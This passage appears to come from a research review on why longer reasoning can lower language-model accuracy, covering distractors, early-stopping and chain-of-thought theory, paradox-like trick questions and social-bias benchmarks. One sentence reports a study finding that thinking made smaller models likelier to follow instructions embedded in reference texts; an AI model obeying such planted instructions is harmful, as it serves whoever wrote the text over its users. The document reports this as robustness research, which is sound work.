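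At the positions where this direction was most active, the models' attention to the irrelevant statement was 1.6 to 3.5 times as high as at comparable positions in the same trace. Attention to the rest of the problem hardly differed. Editing the direction lowered the share of traces that repeated the irrelevant statement's distinctive wording from 64% to 14%, while editing only the sequence-level direction left it at 64%.

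The researchers also had GPT-6-Luna compare traces from the edited and unedited models on 500 altered problems, showing each pair in both orders. After the token-level edit, it found less over-integration in both orders for 51.6% of problems and more for 4.4%. For 42%, its judgment changed with the order. Two other judge models found a smaller improvement. The wording counts are more reliable on this point, although they don't separate using a statement from dismissing it.

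The evidence linking the sequence-level direction to overthinking is weaker. The words it makes more likely are mostly meaningless fragments. Editing it increased correct answers per thousand tokens by 10% on original problems and 27% on altered ones, but the token-level edit produced a 56% increase on altered problems and had almost no effect on originals. This suggests that over-integration causes some of the overthinking, because a model that treats an irrelevant condition as relevant then writes more text trying to make it fit.

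### Shorter traces and the case of grades

Fu and colleagues compared their edit, SWEET, with simpler ways to shorten reasoning, though they did not test a range of reasoning budgets. One of these, budget forcing with a limit of 4,096 tokens, raised accuracy on altered problems from 53.7% to 62.4% and barely changed accuracy on originals. SWEET did better, at 65.5%, but the simple limit achieved almost three quarters of the same gain without changing the network.

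That could mean long reasoning is particularly harmful when a problem contains irrelevant details, but the token limit could also explain the result. The unedited models had to stop at 16,384 tokens even if they had not finished, so some of their errors were probably missing answers, whereas a model forced to answer at 4,096 tokens has at least a chance of being right. Researchers could separate these explanations by forcing an answer at 16,384 tokens as well, or by comparing only the traces that finished on their own.

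Maths distractors also differ from the features in the grades task. A careful reader can tell from the text of a maths problem that a notebook's colour cannot affect its price, but nothing in a zero-shot grades prompt shows that sleep is uninformative in this dataset. A model could therefore be very good at ignoring irrelevant conditions in maths and still penalise a student for sleeping too little.

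To adapt this method to grades, researchers could pair a record that contains only study hours with one that also contains sleep and stress, then extract a token-level direction from the difference. If the shift happens because the model lists the features and adjusts for each, this direction should be most active where the model comments on the extra features, and removing it should restore the correlation between predictions and study hours. Measuring the direction's activity in the same traces at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens would show whether the extra features keep gaining influence or have most of their effect in the first pass through the list.

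## Mathematical models of reasoning that goes on too long

If each reasoning step is simple enough, researchers can calculate exactly whether an answer improves, settles or gets worse as the steps continue. In the theories closest to the grades task, each step adjusts a list of regression weights, one for each feature. An older result about stopping such a calculation early makes these theories easier to follow.

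### Early stopping as a prior

Suppose someone wants to predict an outcome from two uncorrelated features and has a noisy sample of data. Gradient descent starts with a weight of zero for each feature and changes the weights a little at a time to fit the sample better. After $t$ steps, the weight of feature $j$ is

$$w_j(t) = v_j\left[1-(1-h\,k_j)^t\right].$$

Here $v_j$ is the weight that fits the sample best, $k_j$ is the feature's strength (its variance) and $h$ is the step size. Each step closes a fraction $h\,k_j$ of the gap between the current weight and $v_j$, so gradient descent fits strong features before weak ones.

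The following example uses invented numbers, with a step size of 0.5 and strengths of 1 and 0.1. The true weights are 1 and 0, but because of noise, the weights that best fit the sample are 1 and 0.8. The excess error is the amount that errors in the weights add to the mean squared error of the predictions. It equals the sum of $k_j$ times the squared error in each weight.

| Steps | First weight | Second weight | Excess error |
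|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.055 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.064 |

The error is lowest after five steps, when the first weight is almost right and the useless second feature still has little effect. Later steps mostly fit noise.

Starting from zero works like a prior that neither feature matters, and each step weakens that prior. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression, which explicitly penalises large weights. Ridge regression multiplies each fitted weight by $k_j/(k_j+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. If the noise and the prior are both normally distributed, ridge regression with the right $\lambda$ gives the exact Bayesian estimate, and a tighter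 prior means a larger $\lambda$.

Ali and colleagues match $\lambda$ to one divided by the total time, which is the number of steps times the step size. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the strength of the prior. They prove that, for very small steps, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

The two methods still keep different shares of each feature's fitted weight. Five steps in the illustration correspond to $\lambda = 0.4$. Ridge regression would then keep 71% of the first feature's weight and 20% of the second's, while gradient descent keeps 97% and 23%. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* matches ridge regression exactly by giving each direction its own stopping time. In the illustration, those times would be about 1.8 steps for the first feature and 4.4 for the second.

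Ali and colleagues also show that every step of gradient descent is the exact solution to a regression with a separate penalty on each feature:

$$q_j = \frac{k_j}{(1-h\,k_j)^{-t}-1}.$$

After five steps, the implied prior in the illustration penalizes the weak feature about ten times as heavily as the other (0.34 versus 0.03). After 50 steps, the weak feature's penalty has fallen to 0.008 and the prior has almost disappeared.

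### Reasoning as repeated refinement

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, treat a reasoning trace as a calculation of this kind. The prompt contains $L$ examples, each with $D$ features and an outcome, and the model has to work out the weights that produced the outcomes. Each token in the trace holds an estimate of all the weights instead of a word. The next estimate is

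$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = \hat{w}_t + \frac{D}{L}\,A\,X\,(y - X^\top\hat{w}_t),$$

where $X$ holds the features of the examples and $y$ their outcomes. The bracket contains the errors that the current weights make on the examples, and the matrix $A$ turns those errors into changes to the weights. Ordinary gradient descent would use a fixed step size in place of $A$, but this model learns $A$ during training.

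The model trains on $M$ different regression tasks and has one step to estimate the weights for each. It never practises a second step. At test time, it applies the same rule again and again to a new task. All features are independent and equally strong, and the test examples contain no noise. If the true weights are $w$, the remaining error is

$$w-\hat{w}_t = \left(I - \frac{D}{L}\,A\,XX^\top\right)^{t} w.$$

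Every step therefore multiplies the error by the same matrix. In a simplified version with two separate directions, each step multiplies the error in each direction by its own fixed number. Suppose the first error starts at 1 and halves at every step, while the second starts at 0.1 and grows by 10% per step. The total squared error falls from 1.01 to 0.025 after four steps, then rises to 0.45 after 20.

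This curve has the same shape as the early-stopping curve but a different cause. The earlier illustration had a sound update rule and noisy data, whereas here the data are perfect and the model has learned a rule that is wrong in one direction.

### Improvement, saturation and overthinking

Takanami and Pehlevan let the numbers of features, examples and training tasks all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. Only two ratios then matter besides the noise in the training data: examples per feature, $\alpha = L/D$, and training tasks per feature, $\tau = M/D$. For more than one training task per feature, the average squared error per weight after many steps is approximately

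$$\mathcal{E}_t \approx \mathcal{E}_\infty + b\,t^{-1/2}\,\Lambda^t,$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. The growth factor $\Lambda$ is below 1 if $\tau$ exceeds a critical value $\tau_c$, and above 1 if it falls short. The derivation relies on one mathematical condition that the researchers have not proved, but its results agree closely with their simulations.

| Training tasks | Examples | What happens over many steps |
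|---|---|---|
| More than the critical number | More than the number of features | The error falls exponentially to zero |
| Exactly the critical number | More than the number of features | The error falls slowly to zero |
| More than the critical number | Fewer than the number of features | The error settles above zero (saturation) |
| Fewer than the critical number | Any number | The error eventually grows exponentially (overthinking) |

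Saturation happens because the prompt doesn't contain enough information. Fifty examples can't determine 100 weights, however long the model reasons. With unlimited training tasks, the error settles at $1-\alpha$ times its starting value, or half in this case.

Overthinking happens because the model has seen too few tasks to learn a reliable rule. If the training data contain no noise, the formula for the critical value simplifies to

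$$\tau_c = \begin{cases}\dfrac{2(1+\alpha)}{1-\alpha}, & \alpha<1,\\[2ex] 1+\dfrac{\alpha+3}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}, & \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

For 100 features, this requires about 330 training tasks with 25 examples each, 600 with 50 examples, or 350 with 200. The required number of tasks grows without limit as the number of examples per task approaches 100. Adding examples can therefore move a model from saturation into overthinking, although the model may still do better over the first few steps.

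A model that overthinks has a best stopping point. When the number of training tasks is just below the critical value, halving the shortfall doubles the number of useful steps but reduces the lowest error the model can reach by only about 29%.

To check whether the theory depends on its simplifications, Takanami and Pehlevan trained two fuller attention models on tasks with 50 features. One used linear attention and the other softmax attention, the standard kind in language models. Both showed improvement, saturation and overthinking, though the error fell more gradually with softmax attention. The researchers still required every step to use the examples, and the traces were made up of weight estimates rather than sentences.

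In this theory, overthinking can occur even when the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, study what happens when they don't. Their model learns how much to adjust each weight from how much the features varied in training. If the features vary in the same directions at test time, each step multiplies the error in a given direction by about

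$$1-\frac{\text{variance at test time}}{\text{variance learned in training}}.$$

If the training and test variances are equal, one step removes almost all of the error. If the test variance is three times as large, each step multiplies the error by −2, so the error changes sign and doubles in size. Longer reasoning can therefore do harm when a task depends on features that hardly varied in training.

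### Accumulation and amplification

Language models usually do see written reasoning in training. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, add it to the theory by supplying $K$ steps of gradient descent for each training task. The model learns to produce each step from the one before, and at test time it has to continue for longer than $K$ steps. Its update is

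$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = \hat{w}_t + \frac{1}{L}X\left(X^\top\hat{A}\,\hat{w}_t + \eta\,y\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat{A}$ is the matrix it has learned. The correct $\hat{A}$ is $-\eta I$, which makes the model subtract whatever its current weights already explain. A model that has learned this only partly keeps adding evidence from the examples without properly subtracting what it has already counted.

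Whether the model learns the correct rule depends on

$$\varphi = \frac{M(K-1)}{D},$$

the number of informative training steps per feature. The first step of each solution doesn't count because it starts from weights of zero and so reveals nothing about $\hat{A}$. With more examples than features, the model needs $\varphi > 1$, and with fewer it needs $\varphi > 1/\alpha$. For 100 features, 60 tasks with three steps each supply 120 informative steps. That is enough if every prompt has 150 examples, but with 50 examples the model needs more than 200 steps. Once it has enough, it can reproduce gradient descent well beyond the three steps it saw in training.

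Below this threshold, the outcome depends on how errors carry over from one step to the next. In a single direction, the estimate $z_t$ follows

$$z_{t+1} = r\,z_t + \eta\,c,$$

where $c$ is the evidence from the examples and $r$ is the share of the old estimate that carries over. The following table starts from zero and adds 0.1 at every step:

| Steps | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
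| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 116 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 13,780 |

With $r = 0.9$, the estimate approaches 1 and stays there. With $r = 1$, the model counts the same evidence again at every step without correcting for it. This **error accumulation** makes the squared error grow with the square of the number of steps. With $r = 1.1$, the estimate also grows in proportion to its current size. This **error amplification** makes the error grow exponentially. If $c$ is zero, neither happens, because there is nothing to accumulate or amplify. This is why the error can stay bounded in some prompts with few examples, even though the model has not learned the correct rule.

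When a prompt has fewer examples than features, more training can temporarily make long reasoning worse. With very little training, errors accumulate. With somewhat more, the model starts to use its current estimate but uses it incorrectly, which amplifies errors. Further training first keeps the error bounded and then produces the correct rule.

Takanami and Pehlevan found a similar pattern in fully trained attention models with 32 features and 24 examples. Long reasoning worked fairly well after little training, badly after a moderate amount, and well again after a lot. With linear attention, there was a fairly sharp change within the region where reasoning failed, which fits the distinction between accumulation and amplification. With softmax attention, the change was gradual, probably because the equivalent of $r$ can vary during a single trace.

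### An optimal trace length

The theory in *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning as splitting a problem into parts, and doesn't involve learning from examples. For instance, a model can add up seven numbers in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three additions each. More steps make each one easier but give the model more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose a problem requires $T$ operations and the model uses $N$ steps. Wu and colleagues write its accuracy as

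$$A(N) = a\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N,$$

where $a$ is a constant, $C$ is the greatest difficulty that training prepared the model for, and $M$ now stands for how many operations the model can handle in one step. The first bracketed factor is the chance of choosing the right next part, and the second is the chance of solving it. Every step has to be right, so the whole product is raised to the power of $N$. Accuracy is highest at

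$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right),$$

where $W_{-1}$ is the lower branch of the Lambert function, which gives the $w$ that solves $we^w = x$.

For example, when $T=10$, $M=20$, $C=1000$ and $a=1$, accuracy is 50% with one step, 56% with four, 54% with ten and 37% with fifty. Doubling the difficulty raises the best number of steps from four to six, while doubling the model's capability lowers it to two.

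Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on addition problems so that they could set how many operations the models did in each step. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with five steps and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning then moved the model towards five steps. Because the researchers set the number of steps, this is good evidence that too many steps can reduce accuracy.

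They also tested ordinary Qwen2.5 models on 30 difficult maths questions, sampling 60 solutions to each. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. This evidence is weaker because confusion may explain some of the long solutions. Picking the best length after seeing the results also makes the gap look larger.

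Other theories predict an optimal reasoning length for different reasons, so finding an optimum can't by itself show which theory is right. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) attributes the optimum to a balance between underfitting and overfitting, and finds that harder maths problems need longer traces while more capable models need shorter ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes it to limited attention capacity rather than the difficulty of each part. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an optimum but finds no clear one for the hardest of the competition problems it tests.

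### Testing the theories on the grades task

The regression theories describe learning from examples in the prompt, but Gema and colleagues found the shift towards sleep and stress when the prompt had no examples. Without examples, both update rules leave the estimate at its starting value however many steps the model takes, so the theories predict no shift.

This is because Takanami and Pehlevan restrict their second model, partly to stop it from changing its estimate without using the examples. Opus 4 had no such restriction when it reasoned about tiredness and exercise, so it could change its prediction based on assumptions from training or text it had just written.

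With eight or sixteen examples, where the theories do apply, longer reasoning mostly made little difference to the error. This is compatible with saturation or with a rule that converges quickly, but it is weak support for either, because a model that copied the grade of the most similar student would also give steady results. The formulas also assume a very large number of features, whereas the grade records have seven.

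**Early stopping also can't explain why the weight on sleep rose relative to the weight on study hours.** It favours features that vary more, regardless of how well they predict grades. Study hours and sleep hours vary by almost the same amount in the dataset and are nearly uncorrelated. If they were the only features, gradient descent would fit both at about the same speed, and the ratio of the study weight to the sleep weight would hardly change. But in the earlier estimates for Opus 4, that ratio fell from about five to slightly above one. Takanami and Pehlevan's first theory doesn't distinguish the two features either, because it treats all features alike.

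The theory by Wu and colleagues doesn't need examples, and it fits one result well. Predicting a grade takes few dependent steps, while a logic puzzle takes many, so the best reasoning trace should be much shorter for grades. Larger reasoning budgets did make Sonnet 3.7 better at logic puzzles and worse at predicting grades. But the theory only covers whether an answer is right or wrong, and doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. Random mistakes would add scatter, which can't explain why Opus 4's predictions became more correlated with sleep.

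The difference between accumulation and amplification may still be useful if we treat a model's own remarks as the evidence $c$. For example, if each of the five mentions of too little sleep in the shorter trace for student 471 lowered the predicted grade by the same amount, the error would accumulate. If each lowered it by more than the last, the error would be amplified. If the effect shrank each time, the prediction would settle, but possibly on a bad value because the remarks were misleading.

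Opus 4's results look most like this last case, because the correlation between its predictions and sleep soon levelled off. The results for o3-mini are less clear, because its error kept growing.

To test this on an open-weight model, researchers could cut its traces just before and just after each mention of sleep and compare the predicted grades. They would also need to insert neutral sentences of the same length at the same points, because extra text might change the prediction even if it didn't mention sleep.

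## Longer reasoning and misleading cues in other tasks

In the grades task, any feature of a student's life could in principle affect the answer. Gema and colleagues also wrote questions in which most of the prompt is plainly irrelevant to the answer, and several models did worse on these too when they reasoned longer. On other tasks with misleading cues, longer reasoning didn't hurt performance, and on some it helped.

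### Counting an apple and an orange

A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the opening and the final question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, which were either mathematical statements, for example about probabilities, or snippets of Python code that suggest another way of counting. They generated 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

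With little or no reasoning, the models got nearly all the maths versions right. As its traces grew longer, Opus 4 fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90%, both with assigned budgets and in natural runs ranked by length. With code distractors, it fell to about 80% at larger assigned budgets. Gema and colleagues describe these trends as reasoning grew longer:

| Model | Maths, assigned budgets | Maths, ranked runs | Code, assigned budgets |
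|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| o3-mini | No change | No change | Better |
| o3 | No change | Slightly worse | Better |
| o4-mini | Better with several distractors | Worse with several distractors | Better |
| Qwen3-32B | Better | Worse | Worse |
| QwQ-32B | Better | Worse | No change |
| DeepSeek R1 | Noisy | Much worse | No change |

The Claude results are the most convincing. All three models also got worse on the maths version when told they didn't have to use the whole budget, so the instruction to use every token can't be the whole cause. Sonnet 3.7 got worse with just one distractor, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse only with several. In the reasoning traces, models often consider the simple answer and then return to the distractors.

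R1 had the largest fall in accuracy, from 70% in its shortest natural runs to 30% in its longest, with five distractors. But its accuracy showed no clear trend with assigned budgets, which is what we would expect if confusion caused both the length and the errors. Confusion may also explain the results for Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, which became more accurate on the maths version with larger assigned budgets but less accurate as their natural runs got longer.

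A model that gets worse with more reasoning can still be more accurate than one that improves. On the code version, Opus 4's accuracy fell with more reasoning but stayed above o3's, which rose.

### Questions that sound like famous paradoxes

In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, a surprising result known as the birthday paradox. Gema and colleagues wrote 812 questions that sound like famous paradoxes but ask for something trivial. One describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. In 2025, Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page to screen out applicants who used language models.

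Opus 4 and R1 did worse on these questions with longer reasoning, both when reasoning budgets were assigned and when runs were ranked by reasoning length. In their traces, the models typically name the paradox and then apply its complicated solution.

Some of the questions also contained one, three, five or seven maths distractors. When models had assigned reasoning budgets, adding distractors tended to increase accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues explain that the distractors obscure the familiar wording, so o3 answers the question as written instead of treating it as the paradox.

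That is plausible, but a prompt crowded with puzzles might also make it more obvious that the question is a trick. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by leaving out the distractors and replacing the birthdays with something unfamiliar, such as locker numbers. The result for o3 also provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning length, since the model's accuracy stayed fairly stable between its shorter and longer natural runs.

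### Distractors that longer reasoning did not make worse

Gema and colleagues also tried off-topic distractors in the counting questions, about cognitive biases, the essence of an apple, or the behaviour of language models. One distractor about language models claimed that 90% of them agree with the user that there are 4 items. Accuracy stayed close to 100% at all reasoning lengths, falling by at most about 2 percentage points. So even a distractor that names a wrong answer can be harmless if it gives the model nothing to work out.

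Longer reasoning also did not noticeably reduce accuracy for Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3 on GSM-IC, a set of school-level word problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each. The researchers kept only the hardest kind, in which the extra sentence shares the problem's topic, contains a similar number and involves overlapping characters.

Only Sonnet 4 provides a real contrast here, because o3 and o4-mini also handled the maths distractors in the counting task well when the researchers assigned the reasoning budgets. Gema and colleagues point out that the distractors in GSM-IC are easy, while those in the counting task are harder than the question. The GSM-IC traces also stayed below 1,000 tokens, which may have been too short for harm to appear. Adding the counting task's probability puzzles to ordinary word problems would show how much the difficulty of the distractors matters.

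The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues gave nine of them to the same three models:

| Task | What the model has to do | With longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat an ungrammatical sentence without fixing it | All three improved |
| Memo Trap | Avoid completing a well-known phrase in the usual way | o3 and o4-mini improved, Sonnet 4 got worse |
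| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Sonnet 4 improved, the others stayed about the same |
| Modus Tollens | Apply a rule of logic that people often get wrong | All stayed above 98% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repetitive pattern | Sonnet 4 improved |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain a negation | Flat |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new information that would help | Flat |
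| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which good bets always paid off | Little change |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem after many examples that share a different answer | Little change |

On the last two tasks, most models were almost always right whatever the reasoning budget. This is useful evidence because nearly perfect accuracy has plenty of room to fall. In the Hindsight Neglect examples, winning always goes with having made a good bet, which is a spurious correlation. Longer reasoning did not make the models rely on it more.

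Memo Trap is the exception. Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped when it began to reason, then stayed about the same as its reasoning traces got longer. Opus 4's correlations in the grades task followed a similar pattern.

### Whether the first answer is right

Much of the difference between these tasks comes from how good a model's immediate answer is. Suppose that a model answers a share $q$ of questions correctly without reasoning. Reasoning then corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

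$$\Delta = (1-q)\,c - q\,d.$$

If a model starts at 99% accuracy, longer reasoning lowers its accuracy if it turns more than about 1% of the right answers wrong, even if it corrects every wrong one. If the model starts at 50%, turning 12% of the right answers wrong lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points, but correcting half of the wrong ones raises it by 25. The counting questions resemble the first case. The model gets almost all of them right without longer reasoning, so they can show where longer reasoning hurts but leave almost no room for it to help.

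By contrast, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that step-by-step reasoning helped models with cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. ChatGPT models still solved most of the puzzles when the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer without any explanation, so the benefit of reasoning depended on how good the first answer was.

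*BrainBench* (2026) tested models on commonsense questions. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any in the grades experiment. Extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker really wants, where the literal reading is misleading. It hurt performance on trick questions about the scope of a phrase and on simple physics, where the first intuition was sometimes right.

For longer reasoning to be harmful when the first answer is good, the prompt also has to contain something that looks like part of the task and takes work. With off-topic distractors, the first answer was good and longer reasoning did no harm.

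### Later tests with distracting text

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking method on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer runs were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, but more accurate on questions that require several facts and customer-service tasks. With distractors that closely resemble useful text, longer runs were less accurate on all four benchmarks, for every model. Distractors also made the traces longer. As with R1, confusion may explain why the longer runs did worse.

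*Lost in the Noise* shows that adding distractors to a benchmark's prompts can make performance fall, rather than rise, as reasoning gets longer. Results from clean test questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well a system performs when it retrieves many loosely related documents.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on reference texts containing instructions that the model should treat as text rather than obey. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this. It helped only larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses a different part of the network for each token. With thinking off, larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones, so size alone doesn't protect a model.

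The misleading cue can also be in the answer options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what someone in a story believes or wants. The models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. They often worked backwards from the options, looking for a way to justify one of them. Limiting the number of thinking tokens improved the results. The researchers set this limit, so the improvement can't be explained by models reasoning for longer when they are confused. It also helped to have the models reason first and compare their conclusion with the options afterwards.

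*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested for human cognitive biases on 30 items and found no clear difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same four families. The reasoning models' average bias was 0.031 points larger, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so reasoning may increase bias slightly but is unlikely to reduce it much. At every reasoning budget, the models' answers on average moved away from the typical human bias, so reasoning had little human-like bias to correct.

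### Learning a pattern from examples

People do worse at some tasks when they put their thinking into words. One such task is judging whether new strings of letters follow the same hidden grammar as strings they have already seen. Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models tasks like this one in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. Reasoning lowered the models' performance, as Apsel and Jones (2026) recount in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

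A later, larger study, *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models on 8,594 questions from nine datasets. Each prompt gives a few input-output examples that follow an exact rule, and the model has to apply that rule to a new input. The task might be to transform a grid of symbols or translate a sentence into an artificial language. Direct answers were right more often than answers after step-by-step reasoning, by 5.1 percentage points on average. On two datasets, the study varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, and the gap widened as the number grew.

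Part of the reason seems to be that reasoning puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models recite up to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from as high as 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text grew longer. Models did better when their reasoning was moved before the examples, but still worse than when they answered directly, without reasoning.

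The models were also bad at working out the rule in words. On MiniSCAN, one of the translation datasets, 16.7% of their answers after reasoning were right, but they both stated the correct rule and applied it correctly on only 5.3% of questions. They must often have reached a correct answer despite a wrong explanation, which is another reason not to treat a trace as a full account of how a model reached its answer.

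These 16 models write out steps when prompted to, but they are not reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models separately and compared them with models that answered directly. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 26.8% on three datasets, against 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning. R1 was better at visual patterns (27.6% against 21.1%) and worse at translating sentences into logical form (24.0% against 30.8%). R1 and V3 also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

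These results differ from those in the grades task, where example students largely removed the harm from longer reasoning. A model can predict a grade fairly well by finding a similar student among the examples, but it can't translate correctly unless it gets the rule exactly right. Distance from the examples can't explain the shift in the zero-shot grades task, because that prompt contains no examples.

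### Social stereotypes

A model brings stereotypes to a question from its training, as it does the assumptions about sleep and stress. *BBQ* (2021) is a benchmark of more than 58,000 questions about social groups. A question might describe an older and a younger person who have both bought a phone, and ask which one had trouble using it. The ambiguous version gives no indication, so the right answer is that we can't know, while the other version includes the answer in the text.

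Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, and Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, both compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with versions that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two pairs of models that appear in both studies:

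| Study and model pair | Ambiguous, ordinary | Ambiguous, reasoning | Clear, ordinary | Clear, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Tao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 82 | 90 | 79 | 95 |
| Luo and colleagues, Llama 8B | 80.0 | 78.9 | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| Wu, Tao and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 93 | 95 | 93 | 97 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 98.7 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 95.4 |

The studies agree that the reasoning models did better when the text contained the answer, but disagree about the ambiguous questions. The prompts may explain the disagreement. Luo and colleagues asked both kinds of model to reason step by step, while Wu, Tao and colleagues designed separate prompts for different models. Apart from the prompts, the models in each pair differ in their training.

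Wu, Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often amplify stereotypes, but their figures give little support for this. They define their score for ambiguous questions as the share of answers naming a group that go against the stereotype, so a high score is good, yet they often discuss high scores as a sign of bias. This inconsistency hardly matters once we count the stereotyped answers. If every wrong answer named a group, stereotyped answers made up 8% to 10% of all answers to ambiguous questions for the ordinary Llama model, depending on how we read the score, and about 5% for the reasoning version. For Qwen, the share was 2% to 5% for the ordinary model and about 2.5% for the reasoning version.

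Luo and colleagues also turned off reasoning in two of the reasoning models by filling in the trace with a sentence saying the thinking was finished. Average accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Reasoning therefore helped these models overall, though a model trained to reason may do badly without it because the situation is unfamiliar.

In one reasoning model, wrong answers tended to follow longer traces, but length correlated only weakly with correctness. The correlation was −0.16 on ambiguous questions and −0.23 on the others, so length accounted for about 3% and 5% of the variance. Accuracy held up in traces with one or two words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", but it dropped sharply on ambiguous questions when a trace had three or more.

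Human annotators read 300 of the traces and found a repeated stereotype in 85% and invented or outside information in 74%. The invented details resemble Opus 4's speculation that student 471 might be an athlete. But these traces came from an analysis of wrong answers, so they don't show how often the same content appears before a right answer.

Wu, Tao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step for bias, removed every step rated above zero, and gave the rest to an ordinary model. In all four comparisons, the model answered more accurately with the edited trace than with the full one. This suggests that the biased steps lowered accuracy, although the deleted steps may also have included the ones that stated the wrong answer.

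Apsel and Jones found a clear case of reasoning reducing bias. They had models pair words with social groups, for example by choosing a man's or a woman's name for each word about careers or families. A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no tendency either way. They tested 15 stereotypes, 50 times each:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
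| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the best evidence, because it comes from the same model with thinking on and off. Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general.

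One explanation is that reasoning brings in beliefs that a model can state. Developers train models to reject stereotypes, so reasoning about careers and gender can lead a model to correct its first association. When it reasons about a student's grade, it can draw on common health advice about sleep, which makes the prediction worse in this dataset. No experiment has tested this explanation on both kinds of task.

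### Distraction, misapplied memory and changed weights

Longer reasoning goes wrong in different ways in these tasks, and each would need a different remedy:

| What goes wrong | Clearest case | What should restore the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Distraction:** the model works on something that has no bearing on the answer | Puzzles and code in the counting questions | Removing the distractor |
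| **Misapplied memory:** the model recognises a familiar problem and solves that one instead | Questions that sound like famous paradoxes | Disguising the familiar wording |
| **Changed weights:** the model gives too much influence to features that could matter | Sleep and physical activity in the grades task | Evidence about how much each feature matters |

The irrelevant statements that Fu and colleagues added to maths problems also belong under distraction, as do the instructions hidden in reference texts. The pattern-learning results don't fit any of the three well, because even a recited sonnet can weaken the examples' influence.

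The grades result can only be explained by a change in how much weight the model gives each factor, because nothing in a zero-shot prompt marks sleep as irrelevant. Removing sleep from the record would help in this dataset but might hurt in another.

The ambiguous questions about stereotypes come close, since a general belief gains influence without any new evidence, but their text shows that there is no basis for choosing a group. Everyday language provides another near match. When someone says that some of the guests have left, people usually assume that others are still there. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking makes reasoning models take "some" and "or" literally, so that "some" may mean all. A sensible default loses influence even though the prompt contains nothing misleading, much as study hours did for Opus 4. *BrainBench* found the opposite on its questions about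 social intent, where thinking led models away from the literal reading.

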